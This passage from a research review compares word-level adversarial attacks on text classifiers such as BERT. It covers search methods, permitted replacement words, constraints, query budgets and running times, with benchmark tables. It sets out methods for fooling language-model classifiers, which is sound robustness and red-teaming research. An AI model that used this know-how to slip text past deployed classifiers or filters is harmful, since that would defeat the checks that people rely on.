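The larger edits also score worse on automatic measures of quality. On the same Yelp reviews, particle swarm raised the text's perplexity by 47.3% and beam search of width 8 raised it by 20.1%. Sentence similarity was 0.929 for particle swarm and 0.950 for beam search.

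### Short texts

Here are the main methods on the two short datasets, again for BERT with GloVe replacements.

| Search method | Movie reviews: success | Queries | Words changed | SNLI: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient | 19.8% | 14 | 8.61% | 18.8% | 5 | 6.57% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 29 | 9.62% | 18.5% | 22 | 6.77% |
| PWWS | 21.0% | 41 | 7.36% | 19.8% | 26 | 5.63% |
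| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 7.25% | 19.8% | 7 | 5.59% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 21.4% | 95 | 7.22% | 20.1% | 12 | 5.59% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 7.22% | 20.1% | 18 | 5.59% |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 516 | 8.18% | 20.0% | 78 | 5.71% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 8.71% | 20.1% | 1,248 | 5.76% |

Once all the methods choose from the same replacement words, particle swarm's extra queries are no longer justified. On both datasets, beam search of width 8 matches its success rate, changes fewer words and uses a small fraction of the queries. On SNLI, a beam of width 4 is enough. Yoo and colleagues report that particle swarm's success rate was 1.2 points higher than the wide beam's on average, but the lead averaged 2.8 points in the six experiments on Yelp, where the texts are long, and only 0.1 points in the nine on short texts.

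Very short and very long texts reveal little about which search method is better. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* points out that a very short text may have no successful edit in its search space, so every method fails, while a very long text can have so many that every method succeeds. The experiments there therefore use only texts of 10 to 100 words. Both effects appear in the benchmark. On SNLI with GloVe replacements, the methods' success rates cluster just below 20%. On Yelp with HowNet replacements, eight of the ten methods changed the LSTM's prediction on at least 95% of texts.

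Small gaps between methods on the short datasets mean little. One movie review accounts for 0.2 points, and the genetic algorithm and particle swarm give different results on each run. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* ran both attacks ten times on other victim models. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.04 to 0.44 points for particle swarm, and 0.54 and 1.08 points for the genetic algorithm in its two experiments, so a half-point lead for the genetic algorithm could easily be luck.

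Greedy search needs 7 queries per success on SNLI and deletion ranking needs 22, but on Yelp deletion ranking needs fewer. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found that a word has an average of 0.72 neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding at a similarity of 0.9 or more, before the other constraints remove any. Deletion ranking uses one query on every word before it changes anything. Greedy search can test every permitted replacement in the text in fewer queries than that, so if one change is enough, it finishes before the ranking is complete. On a long review that needs five changes, greedy search has to repeat this testing for each change, and deletion ranking needs fewer queries.

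The methods can still perform very differently on short texts. On movie reviews with HowNet replacements, greedy search changed BERT's prediction on 78.6% of texts and deletion ranking on only 53.6%. The BERTScore threshold probably explains this gap. It applies to the whole text, so each changed word in a 20-word review uses up a large part of the permitted difference. An attack that first changes a word whose replacements do little damage may then be unable to change a more important word without crossing the threshold. PWWS, which tests the replacements before it ranks the words, reached 73.6%.

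### What happens under a query budget

These success rates come from attacks with no limit on queries. Yoo and colleagues also measured how many texts each method had successfully attacked as the budget rose from 0 to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp, and from 0 to 3,000 on the datasets of short texts.

On Yelp and the movie reviews, the ranking methods lead at small query budgets, and greedy and beam search overtake them at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lag behind. Ranking methods rise early because they start changing words after one query per word, but their success rate stops rising once they have gone through their list, however large the budget. On Yelp with GloVe replacements, deletion ranking stops at a 33.7% success rate. Its successful attacks took 189 queries on average, compared with 810 for greedy search. An attacker with 200 queries per review therefore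 does better with ranking, and one with several thousand does better with greedy search.

Among the ranking methods, random order and gradient ranking start ahead because they use no queries on ranking. Deletion and the unknown-word token overtake random order at all but the smallest query budgets, so ranking the words by importance is worth the extra queries. These two methods also did at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 experiments, so an attacker without access to the gradients loses little.

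On SNLI the ranking methods don't have this early lead, because the queries they spend on ranking never pay off.

A cap on the number of changed words has a similar effect to a query budget. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares several ways of finding the important words while varying this cap. With a cap of 3 words, the attacks used few queries but often failed to flip the label. Raising the cap to 15 made them succeed much more often but use more queries.

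### Advice from the benchmark, and its limits

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word importance ranking for texts longer than a few sentences. For the highest success rate on long texts, regardless of computation, they recommend beam search or particle swarm. They advise against the genetic algorithm and doubt that PWWS is useful, because greedy search usually succeeds more often and deletion ranking needs less computation.

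The case against PWWS is weaker when edit size matters. In the Yelp experiment with GloVe replacements, it changed 4.36% of the words, compared with 6.85% for deletion ranking, and used 70 more queries. That is a good trade for someone who can't run the 810 queries that greedy search needs. Across the 15 experiments, greedy search's success rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher on average.

The advice on particle swarm applies only to attackers who can wait. If each query takes 10 milliseconds, particle swarm's 20,279 queries per successful attack take about three and a half minutes, while greedy search takes about eight seconds. These estimates include only query time, because the benchmark didn't measure running time.

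The benchmark computes modification rates only on texts that every method flipped, which makes the comparison fair but limits it to the easy texts. In the Yelp experiment, random order succeeded on 29.9% of the 1,000 texts, so the modification rates cover at most 299 of them. They don't show how many words particle swarm changed in the reviews that only it could flip.

Changing the set of texts being averaged can change which method looks best. When Berger and colleagues reran the movie-review experiment with GloVe replacements, greedy search and both beams had the same success rates as before, but the modification rates were higher. Greedy search now had a lower modification rate than the beam of width 8 (9.6% versus 10.1%), whereas in the original benchmark its rate was slightly higher (7.25% versus 7.22%). This is probably because the rerun averages over each method's own successes, so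 the beam's figure includes harder texts that greedy search failed to flip.

The genetic algorithm's query counts are also less stable than those of greedy and beam search. The genetic algorithm averaged 516 queries per success in the original experiment and 2,659 in the rerun, while greedy search averaged 35 both times.

The benchmark is also from 2020, and it tests attacks on BERT-base and an LSTM. The number of queries grows with text length because of how the search methods work, so this pattern should carry over to newer classifiers. The success rates and the size of the gaps between methods may differ.

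### Later search methods with the same replacement words

Two later attacks do better than several of the methods in the benchmark. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* introduced local search, which can undo earlier changes. At each step it considers changing one more word, restoring one original word, or swapping one replacement for another, and makes whichever change raises the score most. It stops when the label flips or no single change raises the score.

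*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* replaced the search methods of five published attacks with local search and kept the replacement words the same. Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 experiments. It also always used fewer queries than the genetic algorithm and particle swarm, often by a factor of ten. For BERT on SNLI, particle swarm succeeded on 76.39% of texts with 2,151 queries, and local search on 76.43% with 233. Compared with word importance ranking, local search still trades more queries for a higher success rate. TextFooler's ranking changed BERT's prediction on 78.6% of movie reviews with 128 queries, while local search reached 92.9% with 614.

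*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores from earlier queries. The model predicts the scores of untested texts and how uncertain each prediction is. The attack then queries the texts with the highest expected improvement and updates the model. To keep the model fast, the attack works on one block of 40 words at a time. After the label flips, it uses further queries to look for a nearby text that still fools the victim model with fewer changed words.

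The experiments run this attack against each rival with that rival's own replacement words. These are the results for BERT on movie reviews.

| Replacement words | Attack | Attack success rate | Modification rate | Queries per attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | 82.0% | 15.0% | 143 |
| WordNet | Bayesian | 88.3% | 14.6% | 94 |
| Counter-fitted embedding | TextFooler | 89.2% | 20.0% | 115 |
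| Counter-fitted embedding | Bayesian | 95.7% | 16.9% | 67 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 90.9% | 17.3% | 6,299 |
| HowNet | Bayesian | 90.9% | 12.4% | 403 |

The Bayesian attack dominates its rival in all three pairs. Here too, the choice of texts affects the comparison of edit sizes, this time by making the Bayesian attack's advantage look smaller. On 500 news items with WordNet replacements, PWWS flipped BERT's prediction on 267, the Bayesian attack on 363, and both on 262. Averaged over each attack's own successes, the modification rates are 18.3% for PWWS and 17.8% for the Bayesian attack. On the 262 texts that both flipped, they are 17.8% and 14.0%. The Bayesian attack's average over its own successes includes about a hundred texts that PWWS couldn't flip, which seem to need larger edits.

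The Bayesian attack wasn't compared with plain greedy search or beam search, which made the smallest edits in the 2020 benchmark. Its advantage in edit size has therefore been shown only against attacks that change more words than they need to.

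## How much do the permitted replacement words change the result?

The permitted replacement words can have a very large effect on the result. In one experiment, TextFooler's search flipped BERT's label on 85% of news items with one set of permitted replacements and on 8% with another. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues doesn't measure this effect because it kept the replacement words the same and changed the search method.

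### Where the replacement words come from

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. Attacks usually pool the sets for all senses, so they may replace a word with a synonym from the wrong sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of the review "I highly recommend it". The only synonym of "recommend" in this sense is "commend", but an attack may produce "I highly urge it" because "urge" is a synonym in the sense of pushing for something. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news items and found that only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

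HowNet labels each sense of a word with sememes, basic units of meaning drawn from a list of about 2,000. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of each has the same labels. This gave 11 to 14 replacements per word on their three datasets, compared with three or four from WordNet or from Alzantot and colleagues' filtered embedding. For "pie" in one review, WordNet has no synonyms, while HowNet gives "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "popcorn" and dozens more. Most of these don't mean "pie", but swapping them in probably wouldn't change whether the review is positive.

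An attacker can get any number of candidates from the counter-fitted embedding by accepting more distant neighbours. *PivotAttack*, from 2026, still takes its replacements from this embedding.

Masked language models such as BERT can also supply any number of candidates. BAE hides the word first, but BERT-Attack leaves it in place and takes BERT's top predictions for that position, which tend to stay closer to the original meaning. Li and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat", where "dog" fits just as well if the attack hides "cat".

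For words that TextFooler had changed in news items, Chiang and Lee collected the top 30 candidates from the embedding and from BERT, both with the word hidden and with it visible. On average, the embedding's 30 candidates included 1.2 synonyms of the word in any sense, compared with 0.4 for BERT with the word hidden and 0.7 with it visible. Most of the other candidates were neither antonyms nor other forms of the word. These figures probably understate the number of usable candidates, because Chiang and Lee used WordNet to identify synonyms, and it has gaps (as with "pie").

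### Which attack uses which constraints

Attacks limit replacements mainly by sentence similarity, word similarity, part of speech and a ban on changing stop words. Some compute sentence similarity over only a 15-word window around the change.

*Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings of eleven attacks. These include the later "faster" and "improved" versions of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, CLARE, which uses a masked language model, and TextBugger, which also changes individual characters. None of the eleven attacks changes stop words. The table adds A2T's sentence similarity constraint and particle swarm's part-of-speech rule, which are in the attacks' own papers but not in Zhan and colleagues' list.

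| Attack | Replacement words | Candidates per word | Minimum sentence similarity | Minimum word similarity | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embedding | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| A2T | counter-fitted embedding or BERT | 20 | yes, threshold not listed | 0.8 | yes |
| Genetic attack, original and faster | counter-fitted embedding | 8 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Genetic attack, improved | counter-fitted embedding | 50 | – | 0.5 | – |
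| TextBugger | counter-fitted embedding | 5 | 0.8 | – | – |
| BAE | BERT | 50 | 0.8 | – | yes |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 48 | 0.2 | – | – |
| CLARE | RoBERTa (distilled) | 50 | 0.7 | – | – |
| PWWS | WordNet | all | – | – | – |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | all | – | – | yes |

Papers give different values for some of these thresholds. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but Zhan and colleagues give 0.5, as does *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). For the original genetic attack, Morris and colleagues give 0.75 and Zhan and colleagues give 0.5. Results reported for "TextFooler" in two papers may therefore come from searches over different sets of texts.

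### How well the constraints work

Chiang and Lee tested whether a threshold on word similarity can separate right-sense synonyms from worse candidates. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The threshold separates right-sense synonyms well from antonyms (0.98) and random common words (0.90), but poorly from synonyms in the wrong sense (0.63). For other forms of the same word the score is 0.43, worse than guessing, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a real synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours edits that break the grammar.

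Sentence similarity is also a weak filter. In news items averaging 38.6 words, Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, and the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set their similarity thresholds at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

### Changing the words and keeping the search method

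Zhan and colleagues ran two search methods, word importance ranking and greedy search, with many combinations of replacement words and constraints. They attacked BERT trained on AG News (news items in four categories), MR (short movie reviews) or SST-2 (short sentences labelled positive or negative), and ran each setting twice on 500 random texts.

On AG News with word importance ranking, raising the number of candidates per word from 10 to 50 had these effects:

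- queries rose by 121%;
- the success rate rose by 19%;
- the share of changed words fell by 15%;
- perplexity, grammatical errors and sentence similarity all improved slightly, by between 1% and 5%.

With more candidates for each word, an attack is more likely to find a highly damaging one, so it can stop after fewer changes. The number of queries rose much less than fivefold, partly because the ranking uses the same number of queries however many candidates there are. WordNet and HowNet also have few candidates, and their results hardly changed as the limit rose. For the other sources, each extra query brought a smaller gain as the lists grew.

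The sources of replacement words also differed when the limit on candidates was the same. Attacks using WordNet and HowNet needed the fewest queries, but those using the embedding and the masked language models succeeded more often. WordNet and the embedding greatly raised perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, while HowNet and the masked models raised it only a little. Replacements from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, sometimes left a text with fewer grammatical errors than the original.

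The constraints had these effects compared with attacks that left them out:

| Constraint | Success rate | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Perplexity | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | lower | fewer | higher | lower | usually fewer |
| Word similarity | lower | sometimes more | sometimes lower | sometimes higher | more |
| Same part of speech | lower | usually slightly more | usually slightly lower | lower | more |
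| No changes to stop words | usually lower | usually fewer | not stated | usually lower | usually fewer |

Every constraint lowered the success rate. Only the sentence-similarity and stop-word constraints reliably improved the quality of the text, though the Universal Sentence Encoder sometimes increased grammatical errors at thresholds above 0.90. BERTScore lowered the success rate less than the encoder did. The part-of-speech constraint increased grammatical errors, which is odd, and Zhan and colleagues don't explain it. The word-similarity constraint also increased them, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that a high threshold favours other forms of the same word.

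### Two standard search spaces

From these results, Zhan and colleagues built two standard search spaces. SSIP (Search Space for ImPerceptibility) is for edits that are hard to notice. It takes up to 20 candidates per word from HowNet, requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and leaves stop words unchanged, but it has no word-similarity or part-of-speech constraint. SSET (Search Space for EffecTiveness) is for finding as many adversarial texts as possible. It takes up to 20 candidates from RoBERTa and has no constraints.

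Zhan and colleagues then reran eight attacks against BERT on AG News and MR, using each attack's original search space and the two new ones. To save time, they reduced both the population size and the number of iterations to 10 for particle swarm and the three genetic attacks.

Zhan and colleagues call their measure of edit size the "Number of Perturbed Words" but do not make clear, in the main text or the appendix, whether it is a count or a percentage. It is almost certainly a percentage. TextFooler scores 19.6 on the movie reviews, which average 20 words, so a count would mean that it changed nearly every word, including the stop words it is not allowed to change. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in these reviews and 22.0% in news items, close to Zhan and colleagues' figures of 19.6 and 23.5.

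The table compares four of the attacks on AG News. The last column lists which of the other three, if any, dominate each attack in the same search space.

| Search space | Attack | Attack success rate | Modification rate | Queries per success | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | TextFooler | 50.6% | 23.5% | 482 | – |
| Original | PWWS | 46.5% | 17.8% | 835 | – |
| Original | BAE | 17.9% | 6.7% | 757 | – |
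| Original | Particle swarm | 56.8% | 14.8% | 15,261 | – |
| SSIP | TextFooler | 8.3% | 6.1% | 947 | BAE |
| SSIP | PWWS | 20.8% | 5.2% | 1,133 | – |
| SSIP | BAE | 9.7% | 4.9% | 790 | – |
| SSIP | Particle swarm | 25.6% | 5.9% | 9,147 | – |
| SSET | TextFooler | 85.2% | 27.8% | 314 | – |
| SSET | PWWS | 82.1% | 22.8% | 612 | – |
| SSET | BAE | 81.6% | 30.7% | 344 | TextFooler |
| SSET | Particle swarm | 94.0% | 16.0% | 14,804 | – |

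Under SSIP, BAE, PWWS and particle swarm are undominated. BAE changes the fewest words and particle swarm succeeds most often. PWWS seems the best compromise because it succeeds twice as often as BAE for about 340 more queries per success. Among all eight attacks, TextBugger is also undominated because it used the fewest queries (615 per success). The improved genetic attack is undominated too, but only because its success rate is 0.3 points higher than that of PWWS, a difference of one or two texts in 500.

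TextFooler and BAE use nearly the same search method. Their success rates differ by 33 percentage points when each uses its original search space, but by only 1.3 points when both use SSIP and 3.5 when both use SSET. Almost all of TextFooler's apparent advantage over BAE therefore came from its replacement words and constraints.

The query figures include failed attacks, because they match the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. Under SSIP, TextFooler's search used only about 79 queries per text because it had few permitted replacements to test, but it attacked 12 texts for each success, so it used 947 queries per success. Under SSET, it used about 264 queries per text and only 314 per success.

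Zhan and colleagues' summary emphasises the gains. Across the eight attacks and both datasets, SSET raised the mean success rate from 52.3% to 82.0%, and SSIP cut the mean modification rate from 16.3% to 7.5%. But in the same rows, SSET also raised the mean modification rate from 16.3% to 19.3%, and SSIP lowered the mean success rate from 52.3% to 27.6%.

Some of SSET's successes may not be valid, because no constraint checks that RoBERTa's suggestions keep the meaning. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "dull" in a review could count as a success. Zhan and colleagues didn't ask people to check the labels. The uses they suggest include testing robustness and adding training data, but a model trained on texts whose meaning has changed would learn wrong labels.

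### Thresholds set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the original genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker also found new errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

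They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds of 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. They added the grammar checker as a constraint, kept TextFooler's search method and called the result TFAdjusted. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
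|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long movie reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (short movie reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The word-similarity threshold reduces attack success more than the sentence threshold or the grammar checker does. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate on short movie reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

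Zang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they loosened the genetic attack's constraints. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of its successful texts that people still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. As a result, the share of attacked texts that yielded an adversarial text people judged valid fell slightly, from about 49% to about 47%.

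Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The attacks' low success rates may also reflect a shortage of words to try. Berger and colleagues found that the average word in the counter-fitted embedding has fewer than one neighbour at a similarity threshold of 0.9. This threshold separates good synonyms from bad ones poorly, so it probably also removes many acceptable ones.

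Some of the remaining successes are also doubtful because, as Chiang and Lee noticed, TFAdjusted often just changes the form of a verb. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors. So TFAdjusted's success rate may be higher or lower than the share of texts whose predicted label a genuine synonym swap could change.

### Does the search space matter more than the search method?

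Zhan and colleagues argue that the search space affects results much more than the search method does. Success rates reported by Morris and colleagues support this. They ran TextFooler's search and the genetic algorithm on short movie reviews with the same constraints. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of texts and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%. Under TFAdjusted's strict constraints, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search method.

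Berger and colleagues found the same pattern on the short movie reviews. Every method from the 2020 benchmark succeeded on 17% to 22% of texts with strict constraints and on at least 99.6% without constraints.

These experiments compare very strict search spaces with very loose ones, so a large difference is expected. Zang and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing WordNet with HowNet, and tested each with two search methods. These are the success rates against BERT.

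| Dataset | WordNet, PWWS search | WordNet, particle swarm | HowNet, PWWS search | HowNet, particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 52.7% | 62.6% | 66.3% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 | 64.6% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| IMDB | 73.0% | 96.2% | 80.5% | 98.7% |

On SNLI, which has the shortest texts, switching to HowNet gained 14 to 16 points and switching to particle swarm gained 10 to 13. On SST-2, HowNet gained 10 points and particle swarm gained 16. On IMDB, which has the longest texts, HowNet gained 3 to 8 points and particle swarm gained 18 to 23. This fits the 2020 benchmark, where particle swarm's lead in success rate was almost entirely on long reviews.

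The search method also affects the number of queries more than the search space does. Under SSET on AG News, particle swarm used 47 times as many queries per success as TextFooler, whereas changing the search space changed TextFooler's figure by at most a factor of three. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the genetic algorithm used 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's search under loose constraints and 164 times as many under strict ones.

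Edit size depends on both the permitted replacement words and the search method. Moving from SSET to SSIP cut TextFooler's modification rate on AG News from 27.8% to 6.1%, a much larger change than any switch of search method within SSIP. When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, almost every attack succeeded, but edit size still varied widely between search methods. Greedy search changed 9.2% of the words with 1,112 queries, and deletion ranking changed 16.4% with 148. A method that picked replacements at random and kept any that helped succeeded on 98.7% of texts with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words.

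## Why is the attack with the fewest queries not always the fastest?

Queries can be a small part of an attack's running time. Singh and colleagues timed three attacks on WordCNN, a small convolutional network, using short movie reviews. A2T used 16 queries per review, BAE 59 and their own attack, GAversary, 92. GAversary was still the fastest, taking 66 seconds, compared with 117 for A2T and 666 for BAE.

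### What the running time consists of

For one text, the running time is roughly

$$\text{running time} \approx \frac{Q \, t_q}{b} + G + N \, t_c + S \, t_s$$

where

- $Q$ is the number of queries, $t_q$ is the time the victim model takes for one, and $b$ is the speed-up from processing several texts together;
- $G$ is the time it takes to generate replacement words;
- $N$ is the number of edited texts that the attack checks against its constraints, and $t_c$ is the time per check;
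- $S$ is the number of passes through surrogate models, and $t_s$ is the time per pass.

$N$ can be much larger than $Q$, because an edit that fails a check takes time to check but is never sent to the victim model. Suppose an attack finds 50 candidates for a word. A sentence encoder checks each one in 5 milliseconds, and the 10 that pass go to the victim model, which takes 10 milliseconds per query. The attack spends 250 milliseconds on checks and 100 on queries. If a stricter threshold lets only two candidates through, the number of queries falls by 80%, but the total time falls by only about 23%, from 350 to 270 milliseconds.

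Batching also makes the number of queries a less reliable guide to running time. A graphics card can process many texts together much faster than one after another, but an attack can only batch texts that don't depend on each other's results. In the earlier example of a 20-word review with ten replacements per word and two changed words, word importance ranking needs about 40 queries in three rounds, one to rank the words and one for each changed word. Greedy search needs 390 queries in two rounds. If a batch of up to 20 texts takes 30 milliseconds and a batch of about 200 takes 100, ranking takes 90 milliseconds and greedy search takes 200, about twice as long for almost ten times as many queries.

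The victim model largely determines which part of an attack takes the most time. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) makes the usual assumption that queries account for most of the computation, which is right for a remote service. In *Learning to Attack* (2020), a commercial service took about one second per query and charged about $0.20 per 100 queries, so the experiments allowed at most 300 queries per text instead of the usual 1,000. At that speed, 300 queries take five minutes and 1,000 take nearly 17, so a few seconds of local computation hardly matter. But when the victim model is small and runs on the attacker's own machine, the other parts of the attack can take much longer than the queries.

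### BERT-Attack, TextFooler and the genetic attack

Li and colleagues timed BERT-Attack and two other attacks on IMDB movie reviews, with BERT as the victim model. The last column below divides each attack's running time in seconds by its query count, assuming both figures come from the same runs.

| Attack | Queries per review | Seconds per review | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 454 | 16.0 | 35 |
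| TextFooler | 1,134 | 42.4 | 37 |
| Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack | 6,493 | 2,582 | 398 |

TextFooler used 2.5 times as many queries as BERT-Attack and took 2.65 times as long, so the number of queries explains almost all of the difference in running time. Li and colleagues also attribute BERT-Attack's speed to the fact that it doesn't use a sentence encoder or a language model to score its edits. But the time per query is nearly the same for both attacks, so either the encoder added little time to each TextFooler query or other work added about as much to each BERT-Attack query.

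The genetic attack, by contrast, used 5.7 times as many queries as TextFooler but took 61 times as long. It runs a language model on its candidate edits to check that they fit the context, which probably explains most of the extra time. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues have results for the genetic attack on only 50 of these reviews, compared with 1,000 for the others.

BERT-Attack needs little computation to generate replacements because it leaves the original words in place, so one pass through BERT gives predictions for every position in the text. An attack that hides a word first, as BAE does, needs a new pass for each word it tries to replace.

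Rare words take longer to replace, because BERT splits them into pieces. If the attack takes the top 48 predictions for each piece, a word of two pieces has $48^2 = 2{,}304$ combinations, and BERT has to score them all before the attack picks the best 48. This scoring doesn't add to the query count. When Li and colleagues made the attack skip such words, the time fell from 16.0 to 14.2 seconds per review, but the attack became weaker, and BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp reviews rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

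### How A2T saves time

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* introduced A2T as an attack fast enough for adversarial training. Apart from ranking words by gradient, A2T differs from TextFooler mainly by checking sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder. It also looks up each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding once and stores them. These are the times for attacking BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

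| Attack | Total seconds | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 | 17.3 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 | 8.8 |
| A2T | 5,988 | 6.0 |

Gradient ranking saves 8,508 seconds, or roughly 40 milliseconds for each query avoided, since deletion ranking takes about 215 queries on an average IMDB review.

A2T saves a further 2,772 seconds, about a third of the remaining time. The faster similarity model probably accounts for some of this, but perhaps not all. According to Zhan and colleagues' list of settings, A2T considers 20 candidates per word and TextFooler 50, so A2T also has fewer edits to check and submit. The experiment didn't test the two changes separately.

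The Universal Sentence Encoder can also take up to 9 gigabytes of a graphics card's memory, about ten times as much as DistilBERT. Training a model like BERT already fills much of the card, so A2T doesn't attack texts while training. It attacks a fifth of the training texts before each pass through the data (an epoch), then trains on the results. Three epochs of adversarial training on 20,000 IMDB reviews therefore require 12,000 adversarial reviews. At the speeds in the table, generating them on one card takes at least 20 hours with A2T and 58 hours with TextFooler. The actual times are longer because A2T replaces each failed attack by attacking another review.

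Gradients make an attack fast only if it uses few of them. A2T needs only one gradient per text, but the attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) optimises the whole text by gradient, which takes forward and backward passes through the victim model, a language model and a similarity model. Each of its queries therefore takes longer than a forward pass through the victim model alone.

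### GAversary: the most queries and sometimes the shortest time

GAversary is a genetic algorithm, like Alzantot and colleagues' attack, but it generates replacements differently. It hides a random word that isn't a stop word and uses up to four words on each side to estimate which point in the GloVe embedding would fill the gap. The words nearest that point are the candidates, and the attack keeps the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

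Each text in the first generation is the original review with five of these mutations. The attack makes a child by copying each replacement from the two parents with a probability of 50%, then mutating the result. The attack stops when a text flips the label or when it reaches the limit on generations.

GAversary changes about 21% of the words in reviews that average 20 words, or about four words per review. Its edits are probably this large because its score doesn't penalise extra changes and the attack doesn't try to restore original words. Its first generation already has up to five changed words.

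Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and A2T on three victim models. The times are total seconds for each run on the short movie reviews.

| Victim model (accuracy before attack) | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Modification rate | Queries per review | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN (76.8%) | BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 59 | 666 |
| WordCNN | A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 16 | 117 |
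| WordCNN | GAversary | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 | 66 |
| LSTM (77.9%) | BAE | 25.0% | 11.8% | 57 | 492 |
| LSTM | A2T | 38.6% | 11.4% | 14 | 116 |
| LSTM | GAversary | 7.0% | 20.4% | 89 | 98 |
| BERT (84.2%) | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 1,484 |
| BERT | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 400 |
| BERT | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 1,547 |

On each of the three victim models, every attack beats each of the others on at least one of strength, edit size and speed, whether we measure speed in queries or in seconds. GAversary is the strongest but makes the largest edits. BAE is stronger than A2T, but A2T is faster.

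On news items, GAversary was again the strongest, made the largest edits and used the most queries. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, while BAE lowered it to 81.6% and A2T to 82.9%. GAversary changed 12.3% of the words, BAE 7.3% and A2T 7.7%. GAversary used 218 queries per item, BAE 123 and A2T 27. Singh and colleagues give no running times for the news items.

On movie reviews, GAversary took 66 seconds in total to attack WordCNN, with 92 queries per review. If all of that time went on queries, BAE's 59 queries per review would take about 43 seconds in total at the same rate, but BAE took 666. By this rough estimate, more than 90% of BAE's time went on other work, mainly running BERT to propose words and the sentence encoder to check them. By the same estimate, queries took about 11 of A2T's 117 seconds.

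With BERT as the victim model, each of GAversary's queries took about 16 times as long as with WordCNN. GAversary's extra queries now add enough time that it is no longer the fastest. If a query takes the same time in all three attacks, queries account for about half of BAE's running time and half of A2T's. These shares are higher if GAversary batches its queries better, which is possible because it has a whole population of texts to test at once.

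Singh and colleagues timed the attacks on a subset of the test set but don't state how many reviews it contained. Without that number, we can't calculate seconds per review or per query, but the ratios between attacks don't depend on it.

### Do GAversary's results support the claims about it?

Singh and colleagues' abstract puts GAversary's running time at about 5% more than its rivals'. The figure is right only against BAE with BERT as the victim model, where the difference is 4%. Against A2T on BERT, GAversary took nearly four times as long. On WordCNN it was ten times as fast as BAE and nearly twice as fast as A2T, so the abstract undersells it there. (A2T's advantage on BERT would be smaller per successful attack, since it succeeded much less often.)

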